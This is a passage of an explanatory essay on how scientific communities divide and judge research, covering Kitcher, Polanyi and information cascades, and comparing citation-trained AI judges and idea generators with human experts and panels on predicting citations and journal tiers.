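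Her attack on the accompanying theorem is harder to answer. Hong and Page assume that no solver working alone always finds the best answer, that all the solvers together always do, and that several copies of one solver do no better than one. Thompson illustrates the consequence with six solvers, one for each face of a die. A group chosen by 50 throws almost certainly includes all six, and a group with all six always succeeds. If the die is thrown 10,000 times and only the best 50 results are kept, the group is almost certainly 50 copies of the single best solver, who sometimes fails. The random group wins because the assumptions make the members of the able group identical, which real scientists are not.

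The simulation also leaves very little room for ability to matter. Because the heights on each landscape are random, a rule's success on one is no reason to expect it to do well on the next, whereas an experienced chemist has usually learned something from one problem that helps with another. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* replicated both of Hong and Page's models and concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that the models can't reliably show when.

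Hong and Page's model still supports a more modest claim, that the best team doesn't by definition consist of the best individuals. Mayo-Wilson, a philosopher of science, points out that many people draw that general lesson from cases like a relay team, where the coach should obviously pick the fastest runners. In *Making the Difference*, Page makes the practical case that two people's tools can achieve more in combination than their separate contributions would suggest. The dispute matters to a hiring committee that must choose between brilliance and variety. It matters less when comparing a field with one of its members, because a field contains its best members as well as everybody else.

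### Dividing the effort

*The Republic of Science* (Polanyi, 1962) compares three ways to organize a group of helpers to finish a giant jigsaw puzzle quickly. If each helper gets a share of the pieces, few of those pieces will fit together. If each gets a copy of the whole set and somebody combines the results at the end, the group will hardly do better than one good person. The helpers do far better if they all work on one puzzle in sight of one another, so that each can watch for the next move that someone else's piece makes possible.

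Polanyi compared science to a group of people working together on one puzzle. Scientists choose their own problems, but they adjust to what others have published. He thought that if they were cut off from one another, they would soon run through their existing problems and progress would stop. Averaging separate forecasts is closer to combining the work of people who each had their own copy of the puzzle, so it captures only part of what a field can do.

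Polanyi also described how a field can reach a verdict that no member holds in full. Each scientist understands only a tiny part of science but can judge work in neighbouring specialities. These areas of judgment overlap, forming chains that connect astronomy with medicine and keep standards roughly equal across them. Polanyi called the result an opinion "not held by any single human mind", most of which each scientist endorses by relying on the judgment of others.

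Polanyi's example of this opinion in practice dates from 1947, when Lord Rayleigh published simple experiments suggesting that hydrogen atoms gave up enormous energies when they struck a metal wire. If true, the finding would have been more revolutionary than nuclear fission. Physicists could find no fault in the experiments, but they didn't believe the results or bother to repeat the work. Polanyi thought they had missed nothing by ignoring it. He admitted that scientific opinion is sometimes mistaken and can suppress original work for a time, but he considered this a risk worth taking to keep out cranks.

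Geologists took that risk with continental drift and were wrong. They dismissed Alfred Wegener's theory using the same kind of judgment as the physicists who ignored Rayleigh. In the 1920s and 1930s, apparently rigorous calculations showed that no force could be strong enough to move the continents. A few geologists, most notably Alexander du Toit, went on developing the theory anyway. Kitcher (1990) argues in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* that geology was better off for their persistence, even if the evidence of the time made it unreasonable.

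The division of cognitive labour is the spread of a community's researchers over different problems and approaches. Kitcher illustrates why it matters with a story about chemists who all want to know the structure of a very important molecule. They can use X-ray photographs, or they can guess and build models. Everybody agrees that the photographs are more likely to work, so every rational chemist uses them. But only model-building works for this molecule, so none of them has found the structure.

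A small calculation shows how much a community can lose this way. Suppose ten scientists can each work on method A, which has a 0.7 probability of being right, or method B, which has a 0.3 probability. If n people work on the right method, they succeed with probability 1 − 0.5ⁿ, so one person has an even chance and each additional person halves the chance of failure.

If all ten choose A, the community succeeds with probability 0.7 × (1 − 0.5¹⁰), or 0.70. Moving one person to B raises the probability to 0.85. If six work on A and four on B, it is 0.7 × (1 − 0.5⁶) + 0.3 × (1 − 0.5⁴), or 0.97. The probability rises even though nobody has learned anything new about the methods and everybody still thinks A is the better bet.

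The gain comes from crowding on A, where the tenth person is nearly useless. Kitcher gives a formula for the best number to put on A when each method's chance of success levels off in this way. Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that A and B are right, N is the number of scientists and k is how quickly a method responds to extra people:

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂)/2k

In the example k is ln 2 and the formula gives 5.6, so the best whole number of people on A is six. Someone should try B unless A is more than 512 times as likely as B to be right. If the work is harder, and each person on the right method has only a 5 per cent chance of success, the tenth person on A is still useful enough that the community does best by putting everybody there. A field gains most from variety when it has many people and a few of them are enough to solve a problem.

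The value of a project therefore depends on what everyone else is doing. With six people on A and three on B, a tenth scientist would add about 0.005 to the probability of success by joining A and about 0.019 by joining B. A judge who always ranks A above B is right about the methods but would send the tenth scientist to the wrong one. Tests in which a model picks the better of two papers or proposals don't measure this part of research taste.

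### Why would anyone work on B?

Kitcher thought a similar difficulty remains even if scientists can believe in A and still work on B. A scientist who only wants to hold true beliefs should also pursue the theory that is more likely to be true, because working on a false one tends to lead to more falsehoods. Working on B makes sense only for someone who cares whether the whole community succeeds, or who has a less noble motive.

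Self-interest can lead scientists to divide themselves well between methods A and B. Suppose that the ten scientists want only to win a prize, and that everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win it. With all ten on A, each has a 7 per cent chance. One who moves to B has a 15 per cent chance, so somebody will move. Others follow until seven are on A and three on B, when nobody gains by switching. The community's probability of success is then 0.96, almost as high as with the best possible split and much higher than if ten scientists with nobler motives all worked on A.

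Prizes work less well when a method needs many people before it makes much progress. Suppose 100 scientists again choose between A and B, with maximum chances of success of 0.7 and 0.3, but each method needs 20 people to reach its maximum and gains slowly at first. Under Kitcher's formula for this case, a scientist who switches to B alone has a 0.2 per cent chance of the prize, compared with 0.7 per cent for staying on A. Nobody switches, although an 80–20 split would make success certain. If four people switched together, each would have a chance of nearly 0.8 per cent. Kitcher concluded that some "local autocracy" can help science, since a laboratory head who switches can bring the graduate students along.

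As Kitcher acknowledged, all of this assumes that scientists can estimate the chances fairly well. Bergstrom, Foster and Song (2016) also find, in *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems*, that self-interest can spread researchers efficiently over problems but doesn't always do so. In their models, sharing partial results can slow discovery, contrary to what most people expect, if it discourages an important scientist from entering the race.

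### Good reasoners in bad groups

The philosophers Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks (2011) generalise Kitcher's point in *The Independence Thesis*. They argue that rational individuals can form an irrational group and that irrational individuals can form a rational one. They set out four criteria for rational inquiry and prove that, by these criteria, the verdict on individuals can differ from the verdict on their group. Rules for how one scientist should reason therefore don't settle how a scientific community should be organised, or vice versa.

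A simple case of the first claim is an information cascade, in which people decide one after another and can see what others chose. Suppose that each person has a private hint that is right 70 per cent of the time. If the first two people choose the same option, the third should choose it too, even if their own hint favours the other option, because two hints outweigh one. Everyone after that is in the same position and should also follow. The group ends up on the right option about 84 per cent of the time, however large it is. If people had voted without seeing one another's choices, a majority vote among nine people would have been right 90 per cent of the time, and a larger group would have done better still. Scientists who follow others in deciding what to cite or work on may be in a similar situation.

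The second claim, that irrational members can make up a rational group, is more disputed. A person who stubbornly follows a private hint reveals it to everyone who comes later, which helps the group but makes that person less accurate. Rich and Liu (2024), in *The Independence Thesis in Practice*, accept that individual and group rationality can differ in theory, but they doubt explanations that credit a real group's success to its members' irrationality. They suggest that cascades are better understood as a problem of cooperation over knowledge. On that view, du Toit need not have been irrational, because he may have been doing a job that geologists needed someone to do.

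Du Toit would have scored poorly on a test graded against the field's verdict in 1930, and he might also have scored poorly on one that asked for honest probabilities. He was valuable to geology because he worked on something that almost nobody else would.

Experiments suggest that people can see too much of one another's work. Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, ran 16 competitions in which groups of data scientists worked on hard statistical modelling problems. Participants adopted another person's solution only if it was better than their own. The groups with less efficient communication networks consistently found better solutions. Fast communication presumably let a fairly good solution spread before anyone had found a very good one. Polanyi's helpers are in less danger of this because a jigsaw piece either fits or doesn't, so there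 is no fairly good solution for them to settle on.

### How well do fields choose problems?

Kitcher showed that a community could divide its work well, but not whether real communities do. The largest attempt to find out, *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery* (Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues, 2015), studied biomedicine. It treated knowledge as a network built from millions of papers and patents published over 30 years. The points in the network are mostly chemicals, and two are linked when a publication reports a relationship between them. A chemical counts as important if it has many links, and a problem counts as difficult if it would link two chemicals that are far apart.

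Rzhetsky and colleagues then worked out which strategy would produce the pattern of links that scientists had published. Scientists mostly stayed close to important, well-studied chemicals, and they became more cautious over the years. Caution suits a new field, where nearby experiments often succeed, and a career that depends on steady publication. It becomes wasteful in a mature field, because researchers keep studying what others have already covered.

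To find out how wasteful the scientists' strategy was, the researchers ran thousands of alternatives on a supercomputer, using a sample of the network, and counted how many experiments each needed to uncover it. Many were much more efficient than the strategy scientists followed. The better ones took more risks and tried more distant connections as the field matured, which was the opposite of what biomedicine had done. Publishing failed experiments also sped up discovery, since other people could then avoid repeating them.

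UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015) also describes a companion study by three of the same researchers. Scientists were six times as likely to work on a known link as to report a new one, and this ratio stayed stable over 25 years while the number of possible new links grew enormously. Papers that reported new links received more citations on average, but their citation counts varied more. The researchers concluded that the extra reward was too small to make up for the risk. A young scientist who needs publications will sensibly choose the safer project, so a field can choose badly as a whole even when each scientist in it chooses well.

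Other studies have similar findings. *The clinical trials puzzle* fits a model of drug development to past choices. In the model, developers keep returning to proteins that someone has already tested. They try only about 21 new protein targets a year, and a single protein is the target of 175 drugs, or 17 per cent of the total. *The speed of information propagation in the scientific network distorts biomedical research* found that scientists combined facts into new discoveries faster when those facts were already close together in the citation network. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) shows that data on past attempts can even hinder a breakthrough, because people may settle for a fairly good option in the data and stop looking.

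These results suggest that a field's choice of problems could be improved. But the amount of waste is uncertain, because the network represents knowledge crudely. The science writer Philip Ball, in *Scientists are playing it too safe when choosing topics for investigation*, notes that finding out how a known drug works can be very useful without adding a link. Some repeated work is also replication, which biomedicine probably needs more of. And the simulated strategies searched for links that scientists had already published. The literature contains little about risky experiments that failed, so it may make bold strategies look more efficient than they were.

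The simulations also don't show that any one scientist would have chosen better than the field. They compare biomedicine with strategies that a computer selected from thousands after the links were known. The closest evidence about individuals is that winners of Nobel and other major prizes introduced new chemicals and relationships much more often than their colleagues did. But prizes go to people whose risks succeeded, and nobody has counted the equally bold scientists whose risks failed, so we can't tell whether the winners were better at telling good risks from bad ones.

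## What does an AI learn from a field's record?

A field's papers show what its researchers chose to study as well as what they found. A model trained on biomedical papers could therefore learn the field's caution in choosing what to study as easily as it learns the chemistry. Whether it can also learn to judge research better than those researchers depends on which answers its training rewards.

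### Training on community feedback

Tong and colleagues first published their method in March 2026 and have since revised it. They use reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, each answer gets a score, and training makes the kinds of answer that scored well more likely. They first train a judge model on citations, then use it to train a second model to propose ideas.

The training pairs come from 2.1 million papers posted on the preprint server arXiv up to the end of 2024. The two papers in each pair are matched by subfield and date, so neither has the advantage of being older or in a busier subject. Tong and colleagues kept a pair only if the more cited paper led by at least eight citations and by at least 30 per cent of its own total. A paper with 100 citations could be paired with one that had 70, but not one that had 75. Physics supplied 83 per cent of the 720,341 pairs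 and computer science 10 per cent, so the "community" behind this feedback is mostly physicists.

For each pair, the model makes eight attempts at reading both titles, abstracts and dates, writing out its reasoning, and naming the paper it expects to have more citations. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The training program then subtracts the average of the eight scores from each score and divides by their standard deviation. If six answers are right, the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer ends up with about +0.6 and each wrong one with about −1.7. Training makes reasoning with a positive adjusted score more likely and reasoning with a negative one less likely. If all eight answers are right, every adjusted score is zero and the model learns nothing from that pair.

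The labels contain no reasons. The model has to come up with its own, and training strengthens whichever ones predict citations, good or bad.

### How well does the judge predict citations?

The test shows the judge each pair of papers twice, in opposite orders, and gives credit only if the judge is right both times, so random guessing would score 25 per cent. The smallest model scored 5 per cent before training, presumably because it nearly always picked the same position regardless of which paper was there. Part of any gain on this test may therefore come from learning to ignore the order.

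The best judge started out as Qwen3-30B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The table gives its accuracy before and after training.

| Test | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Main test: 1,000 pairs from all fields | 69.7 | 82.7 |
| 904 pairs of papers from 2025 | 71.7 | 83.1 |
| 611 pairs ranked by peer-review score | 76.8 | 88.5 |
| 599 pairs ranked by online attention | 78.1 | 86.3 |
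| 160 pairs of biology preprints | 65.0 | 70.6 |
| Mathematics, after training on computer science only | 79.9 | 83.3 |
| Physics, after training on computer science only | 64.4 | 70.9 |

GPT-5.4 Thinking, an OpenAI model with no special training for the task, scored 81.6 per cent on the main test. The judge's lead of 1.1 percentage points could easily be luck, since each score has a standard error of about 1.2 points. GPT-5.4 was ahead in computer science, by 87.5 per cent to 83.5. A leading general model has evidently learned much of what can be learned from citations, though its training data may also have revealed which of these papers became famous. The special training brought a fairly small model up to about the same level.

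The papers from 2025 are a better test of foresight, because the judge's training pairs stopped at 2024. To rule out memory altogether, Tong and colleagues separately tested 194 pairs from September to December 2025, after Alibaba had released the underlying model. Accuracy still rose from 69.6 to 81.4 per cent. But they took the citation counts in July 2026, so the labels for the 2025 papers reflect only seven to 19 months of citations, while their definition of impact includes all future citations.

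Some of the judge's skill carries over between fields. Training on computer science alone improved accuracy in physics by 6.5 points, compared with 16.8 points for training on every field. The difference suggests that much of a physicist's taste is specific to physics. It could also reflect the amount of training data, because the computer science pairs make up only about a tenth of the full set, and each doubling of the number of examples added roughly the same amount of accuracy. In biology, the gain of 5.6 points is weak evidence because it amounts to only nine more pairs judged correctly.

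A judge could score well on such tests by recognising famous laboratories or fashionable subjects. Tong and colleagues therefore assembled 541 pairs in which both papers came from the same computer scientist, in the same subfield and the same quarter of the year, and another 245 pairs with very similar topics. Training still added 8 to 12 points to the scores of the two Qwen3 models they tried, so fame and topic can't be the whole explanation.

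A more serious difficulty is that the judge reads abstracts, which usually include the results. An abstract that reports a large improvement contains information that nobody could have had when choosing the project. The test pairs are also easier than most real choices. In the main test, the more cited paper had at least 32 more citations than the other and at least twice as many. The peer-review pairs matched papers from the top tenth of a conference's submissions with papers from the bottom tenth. A laboratory head usually chooses between proposals much closer in quality.

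### From judging ideas to proposing them

To train the idea generator, Tong and colleagues gave a model the title and abstract of a highly cited paper from 2025 and had it write eight follow-up ideas. The judge compared each idea with the other seven, and the idea's score was the share of those comparisons it won. They did this for 4,000 papers.

Three other language models then voted on whether the trained generator or the original model had the idea with more potential impact. The trained generator won 81.5 per cent of the time. When Tong and colleagues repeated the training with a judge that had never learned from citations, the generator still won 73 per cent of the time. Evenly matched models would each win 50 per cent, so nearly three-quarters of the advantage remained without citation training. Nobody has carried out any of these ideas, so the votes show only that they appeal to language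 models.

In *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) tried to remove some of the clues in finished papers. They objected that comparing papers with different aims lets a model rely on a topic's popularity or on how a paper phrases its results. They had a language model extract the research goal and the proposed idea, but not the findings, from each of about 100,000 computer science papers. They sorted the papers into five levels by citation rate, from less than one citation every three years to 40 or more a year.

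After training on half of these papers, a small model named the correct level 48.0 per cent of the time on papers it had not seen. GPT-5, without special training, was correct 27.7 per cent of the time, and guessing would be correct about 20 per cent of the time. The trained model was within one level of the right answer 91 per cent of the time. This task is closer to judging an idea in advance, although people who describe an idea after the experiment tend to describe the version that worked.

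Kale and colleagues used the other half of the papers to train an idea generator. Three OpenAI models judged by majority vote whether each idea was impactful compared with the one in the real paper. By this measure, 30.7 per cent of the untrained generator's ideas were impactful. Teaching it to imitate the real papers lowered this to 26.6 per cent, and then rewarding it for high predicted citations raised it to 51.7 per cent. GPT-4.1 rated 82 per cent of the final ideas impactful, and GPT-5.1 only 20 per cent. All three models ranked the rewarded generator first, so the ranking is more believable than any of the percentages. Citation counts are verdict labels, although Kale and colleagues describe them as an "outcome-grounded" signal.

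Proposals that are each good may still be too similar to one another. *PreScience* (2026), a test of scientific forecasting from the non-profit AI institute Ai2, includes a simulation of 12 months of AI research. In each simulated month, models choose teams of authors, select earlier papers for them to build on, and write the titles and abstracts of new papers, which are then added to the literature. Each simulated paper was about as different from earlier work as a real paper would be. But the simulated papers became more and more similar to one another, while real researchers covered a wider range of ideas.

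Ai2 traced the loss of variety to the writing step, because the simulated teams and their reading were more varied than those of the real teams. Researchers guided by such a model could all end up working on the same method, each for sensible reasons, like Kitcher's chemists.

### Can a model surpass its teachers?

A model that learns from many people's verdicts can be more accurate than any of them if their errors are independent. Suppose that each of 101 judges picks the better of two papers 60 per cent of the time. On average, 60.6 of them vote for the better paper, with a standard deviation of about 4.9. The majority is wrong only when 50 or fewer vote correctly, which is about two standard deviations below the average. That happens about 2 per cent of the time, so the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. A model that learned to predict the majority's choice would be just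 as accurate.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the effect in chess in *Transcendence*. They trained models only to predict the next move in human games from the website Lichess, using games by players below a certain rating. They did not give the models the rules or any ratings.

A model trained in this way learns how often people play each move in a given position. If 60 per cent of players would make a strong rook move and the rest would blunder, a model that chooses at random in the same proportions blunders 40 per cent of the time. Its skill is then the average of the players it learned from, and Zhang and colleagues prove that it can't beat the best of them. But developers can reduce this randomness by lowering a setting called temperature. Near zero, the model always plays the most popular move, which amounts to a majority vote.

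With the temperature near zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at roughly 1500. A player rated 1500 can usually expect to score over 90 per cent against one rated 1000. Much of the improvement came from a few positions. Weak players often play reasonably until they make one bad mistake, and the vote removes these mistakes because different players make different ones.

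The model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 played no better than those players. Zhang and colleagues found that the moves in its training games varied less, and they suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles an erratic player rated 1500, but a player rated 1500 does not resemble an erratic player rated 2000. Stronger players presumably make fewer careless errors that could cancel out, and share the weaknesses that remain. This is discouraging for research taste, because experienced scientists in one field have often learned from the same people and papers. Zhang and colleagues also caution that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions that a human expert could not.

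In a follow-up, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had simulated experts write about an invented world, so that the model couldn't already know the facts. Each of 100 experts was right about only 20 per cent of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. The model learned to answer more than 80 per cent of questions correctly, because the experts' wrong answers were scattered. The right answer was therefore still the most common, even though most experts were wrong about any given fact. Most tests of research taste offer only two answers, so wrong answers can't scatter.

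Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that people who know little about a subject often share the same misconceptions. A model can still outperform each of its sources if people write mostly about what they know. The model then learns law mainly from lawyers and chemistry mainly from chemists, and has a wider range than either. Scientific papers largely meet this condition, since specialists write most of the papers on any topic. Citations meet it less well, because researchers also cite well-known work from outside their speciality.

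### Mistakes that the whole field makes

The figure of 98 per cent depends on the judges being right 60 per cent of the time on every question. Suppose they are right 70 per cent of the time on four-fifths of the questions, but a fashionable mistake leaves them right only 20 per cent of the time on the rest. Their overall accuracy is still 60 per cent (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2), but a majority vote of 101 judges would get almost all of the first group right and almost all of the second wrong, scoring about 80 per cent. Adding a million judges would make no difference, because voting, like averaging, doesn't remove errors that the judges share.

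Suppose a tester grades models against the majority's verdicts instead of the truth. A model that copies the majority would score 100 per cent, while one that always picks the better paper would score 80. If developers trained the second model on these verdicts, it would lose reward whenever it was right and the majority was wrong, so its judgment would get worse as its score improved.

Tong and colleagues' citation test has this limit. Their best judge disagreed with the field, or changed its answer when the papers were shown in the opposite order, on about 17 per cent of the main test pairs, and nobody can tell from the score whether it was right in any of those cases. Training on other verdicts, such as the tier of the journal that published a paper, has the same limit.

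Waiting longer would help somewhat. A tester could train a model on the citations papers received in their first two years, then grade it on citations 20 years later. A model that did well would have predicted where the field changed its mind. It would still get no credit for spotting an error the field never corrected.

Outcome labels can show that a model has surpassed the people it learned from. In the chess study by Zhang and colleagues, the training data consisted of verdicts, since each move records what a player thought best, but the models' ratings came from games they won or lost. The study could therefore show that the models played better than their teachers. A test of how often a model matched the players' moves would have penalized the same strong play wherever most players blundered. However, outcome labels exist only where somebody has run the experiment, while citations are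 available for almost every published paper.

### Is the model a mind or a library?

A model that pools the verdicts of thousands of researchers is more like a market price than a brilliant colleague. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) takes this view of large models in general, classing them with writing, libraries, markets and bureaucracies as inventions that let people use what other people know. A price condenses many facts about production into one number, which buyers can act on without understanding them. A language model similarly condenses an enormous body of text. On this account, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants. Shalizi (2025), a co-author of the paper, describes such models on a personal website as "not so much minds as a new form of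 information retrieval".

If a citation judge is a cultural technology, comparing it with one scientist is like comparing a library with one of its readers. A cultural technology can still perform well. Prediction markets often beat individual forecasters, but people don't take that as evidence that a market is highly intelligent.

It does imply a weakness in rare cases. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as social technology*, Farrell and Shalizi argue that training a statistical model to do well on average means accepting worse performance in rare situations for the sake of common ones. Such a model may handle new cases badly without any sign that it is doing so. This would be a serious fault in a judge of research, because the ideas that matter most are rare and new. It fits Ai2's finding that highly cited papers are the hardest to forecast, though extreme successes are hard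 for any forecaster to predict, including humans.

Philosophers have challenged the comparison with libraries. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) first defend it against the objection that models write sentences nobody has written before. They argue that such sentences can still get their meaning from the human text behind them. But models also make up new names and use them to refer to new things, which is easier to explain if the model has limited beliefs and intentions than if it only passes on what people wrote. On one theory of the mind, interpretationism, such cases are evidence that models have these beliefs and intentions. This matters for whether a model is an agent, but a model could have beliefs about research and still judge it poorly. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (2026) takes a middle position, treating language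 models as both products of cultural evolution and new agents within it.

On baselines, the best reply is that scientists borrow most of their judgment too, so a model's borrowing is no reason to refuse to compare it with them. James Evans, who with three co-authors called large models cultural technologies, has since developed this argument. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) hold that human intelligence is "already a collective property, not an individual one" and describe language models as the latest stage in the accumulation of culture, after language, writing and bureaucracy.

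Evans and colleagues also point out that when developers reward a model only for right answers to reasoning problems, it begins to write out exchanges between several points of view, with questions and corrections. Retrieval doesn't easily explain this. Nobody trained the models to do it, and encouraging more of it improved their accuracy. The models must have found the pattern in human writing, but how much they used it depended on whether it led to right answers, not on anyone's approval.

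The same distinction applies to research taste. The library comparison fits a judge trained on citations, because it is rewarded only for matching opinions that researchers have already expressed. The comparison would fit less well for the model Greenblatt has in mind, which would learn from tens of thousands of new experiments whose results no library could already contain. Farrell and colleagues don't rule out such systems, since they see no reason in principle why a machine could not one day test its beliefs against the world.

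### Knowledge that nobody has put together

Published papers can together contain discoveries that none of their readers has made. The information scientist Don Swanson called these "undiscovered public knowledge" in 1986. His best-known example is Raynaud's syndrome, in which blood vessels in the fingers narrow painfully in the cold. Some medical papers reported that patients tended to have thicker blood and stickier platelets than other people, and others reported that fish oil made blood thinner and platelets less sticky. The two groups of researchers hardly cited each other, and apparently nobody had proposed fish oil as a treatment. Swanson, who was not a doctor, made the connection by reading both sets of papers. A small trial published in 1989 found that fish oil delayed attacks in patients who had the syndrome on its own, but not in those who had it because of another disease.

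Since a language model reads both sets of papers during training, it might make such connections by itself. Abreu and colleagues tested a simple version in their invented world. One expert might know the town where a painter was born, and another might know which country the town is in. Neither could name the painter's country of birth, but a model trained on both experts' writing can learn to do so. A real literature contains so many facts that can be joined this way that finding a link is easy, but deciding which link deserves a clinical trial still takes research taste. A model also cannot learn from the published record what scientists know but never wrote down, or the failed experiments they never published.

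Jamshid Sourati and James Evans (2023), in *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence*, looked for connections that scientists are unlikely to make. They built a network linking researchers to the materials and properties that appeared in their papers, then traced random paths through it. If many paths joined a material to a property, some researchers were well placed to notice that the two belonged together. Including this information improved predictions of future discoveries by up to 400 per cent over methods that used only the content of papers, so what scientists discover next evidently depends a good deal on who already knows what.

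Sourati and Evans then used the same network in reverse, to search for "alien" hypotheses, combinations that looked scientifically promising but that few people were in a position to notice. Later papers aren't a fair test of these hypotheses, because the method picks ideas that scientists are unlikely to publish soon. Sourati and Evans therefore checked them against scores from physical theory and simulations, which are closer to outcome labels than citations are, although they aren't measurements. A judge trained on citations would probably rank many of these hypotheses low, since few researchers work close enough to them to cite them.

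## How do AI judges score against one expert and against a panel?

A model trained on citations can agree with its field most of the time, but that agreement rate is hard to interpret unless people take the same test, and few researchers have arranged this. Experts are expensive and each can judge only a few items, so comparisons usually include much less data from people than from AI. Some tests compare a model with one person, while others use several people who vote or people who have discussed the question.

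### Management ideas in four journal tiers

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, scored both individuals and panels on the same items. The management scholars on the team had already sorted 19 management journals into four tiers (exceptional, strong, fair and limited). The team took 120 articles published after June 2025, 30 from each tier. A language model condensed each article into a pitch of 120 to 150 words, with instructions to leave out the results, the journal and the authors. The correct answer was the tier of the article's journal, which makes it a verdict label. Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

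The 48 experts were journal editors and editorial board members, and each rated eight pitches. On average they chose the right tier 36.2 per cent of the time. Their majority vote was right on 41.6 per cent of the 89 pitches where the vote didn't tie. A second group of 174 junior researchers, including doctoral students and postdocs, chose the right tier 31.7 per cent of the time on average, and their majority vote was right 40.8 per cent of the time.

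Eleven leading general-purpose models averaged 31.1 per cent, and the best of them, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 38.8. The team then fine-tuned four models on 4,479 other pitches and their tiers. These models scored between 55.0 and 59.2 per cent. The best was Qwen3-4B, which is small enough to train in about an hour on a single chip.

The experts' 41.6 per cent is 37 right answers out of 89, which leaves out 31 tied pitches. If every tie had counted as right, they would have scored 68 out of 120, still below the best model's 71, so leaving out the ties doesn't explain why they lost.

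### Where the lines between tiers fall

Part of the model's lead comes from fine-tuning on thousands of examples that show where the journals draw the lines between tiers. The experts had only a written rubric, and they hardly agreed on exact tiers. Their Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 for complete agreement, was 0.047. They reached 0.307 on a similar measure that counts near misses as partial agreement. They shared a rough sense of which ideas were better but drew the lines between tiers in different places.

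General-purpose models had the same difficulty. Claude Opus 4.6 put 87 per cent of the pitches in one tier, and six of the 11 models never used the lowest tier. The models did much better when they only had to pick the better of two pitches. GPT-5.2 was right 78.7 per cent of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 77.3 per cent, where guessing would score 50. Fine-tuning raised GPT-4.1's score by about eight points on this task, from 76.0 to 84.3 per cent, and by about 30 points on the four-tier task, from roughly chance to 55.0 per cent.

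The experts rated pitches one at a time, so there is no human score for the paired version. Their rough agreement on the order of the pitches suggests they would score considerably better on it. Given the paired results, Gong and colleagues go too far in concluding that general language ability did not enable the leading models to tell good ideas from weak ones.

Another worry is that the fine-tuned models learned which topics and styles journals in each tier prefer. The team replies that models without fine-tuning would beat chance if such surface clues were enough. This reply is weak because nobody had shown those models which clues go with which tier.

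A test with shorter pitches is better evidence, though the results are mixed. When the team cut the pitches to a few sentences, the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 still scored 49.2 per cent, but the smaller GPT-4.1-nano fell from 57.5 to 33.3 per cent. The smaller model evidently relied on details in the longer text, some of which also hint at results. For example, a sample pitch about listing video-game skills on a résumé mentions "actual hiring biases", which the study was designed to look for.

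Journals' standards also change over time, so a model trained on older articles can learn a partly outdated standard. A model fine-tuned on articles from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7 per cent on the new pitches, which still beat the editors' vote, but the same model trained on recent articles scored 58.3 per cent. The model with older examples used the top tier about 50 per cent too often, presumably because top journals have become harder to get into.

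### Three editors and a whole field

The expert panel is a poor stand-in for management research as a field. Each pitch had 3.2 expert ratings on average, and three people choosing among four tiers will often tie. The median expert finished in 923 seconds, or about two minutes per pitch, whereas a journal's referees read the whole manuscript and can ask for changes.

The junior researchers' results show how much panel size matters. With about 21 ratings per pitch, their majority vote scored 40.8 per cent. When the team repeatedly drew smaller groups of juniors to match the size of the expert panels, the vote averaged 36.1 per cent, nearly five points lower. If 21 experts per pitch gained as much, they would score around 46 per cent, still well below the fine-tuned models. This projection is rough, but it makes it unlikely that the small size of the expert panels accounts for the whole gap.

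No matter how large the panel is, the test can't show that a model judges ideas better than the field does, because the field's own decisions count as the correct answers. Those decisions also involve some luck, because peer reviewers agree only weakly with one another (the team cites an average kappa of 0.17 across 48 earlier studies). Different referees might have sent some of the 120 articles to other journals, so the field would not score 100 per cent either if it judged them again.

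The experts and the models also seem to have succeeded on different pitches. The team calculated that the experts' majority, a pair of fine-tuned models working together, or both were right on 77.5 per cent of the 89 untied pitches. The model pair was right on 60.8 per cent of all the pitches. If it did equally well on these 89, and its successes were independent of the experts', at least one of the two would be right about 77 per cent of the time (1 − 0.584 × 0.392, using their error rates), which is almost exactly the observed figure. If both had been responding to the same quality in the ideas, they should have been right on the same pitches more often. The models may have learned what journals accept while the editors were judging something else.

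Gong and colleagues also fine-tuned models for seven other social sciences, and their scores ranged from 55.0 per cent in public administration to 85.5 per cent in psychology. They had human scores only for management, so the psychology model may score far higher than psychologists would, or psychology journals may be easy to tell apart.

### Researchers who had talked it over

In the test of AI safety proposals by Baig and colleagues, people scored 77 per cent and the best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, scored 60 per cent. But the human score doesn't measure how well a researcher does working alone.

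Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three proposals for each of 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them overall from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal, first alone and then again after discussing their disagreements with a partner. The schedule allowed about six minutes per proposal for working alone and four for discussion. The table gives the percentage of proposal pairs on which a researcher's preference matched those of the two researchers in the other discussion pair.

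| Judgments included | Before discussion (%) | After discussion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 53 | 49 |
| Only those made with strong confidence | 59 | 68 |
| Strong confidence, scores at least two points apart, different research questions | 59 | 79 |

Discussion alone did not change overall agreement, and keeping only confident judgments raised it by just six percentage points. Doing both raised agreement from 53 to 68 per cent, although the 68 per cent figure is based on only about 60 comparisons. Discussion apparently helped people recognise which of their judgments deserved confidence.

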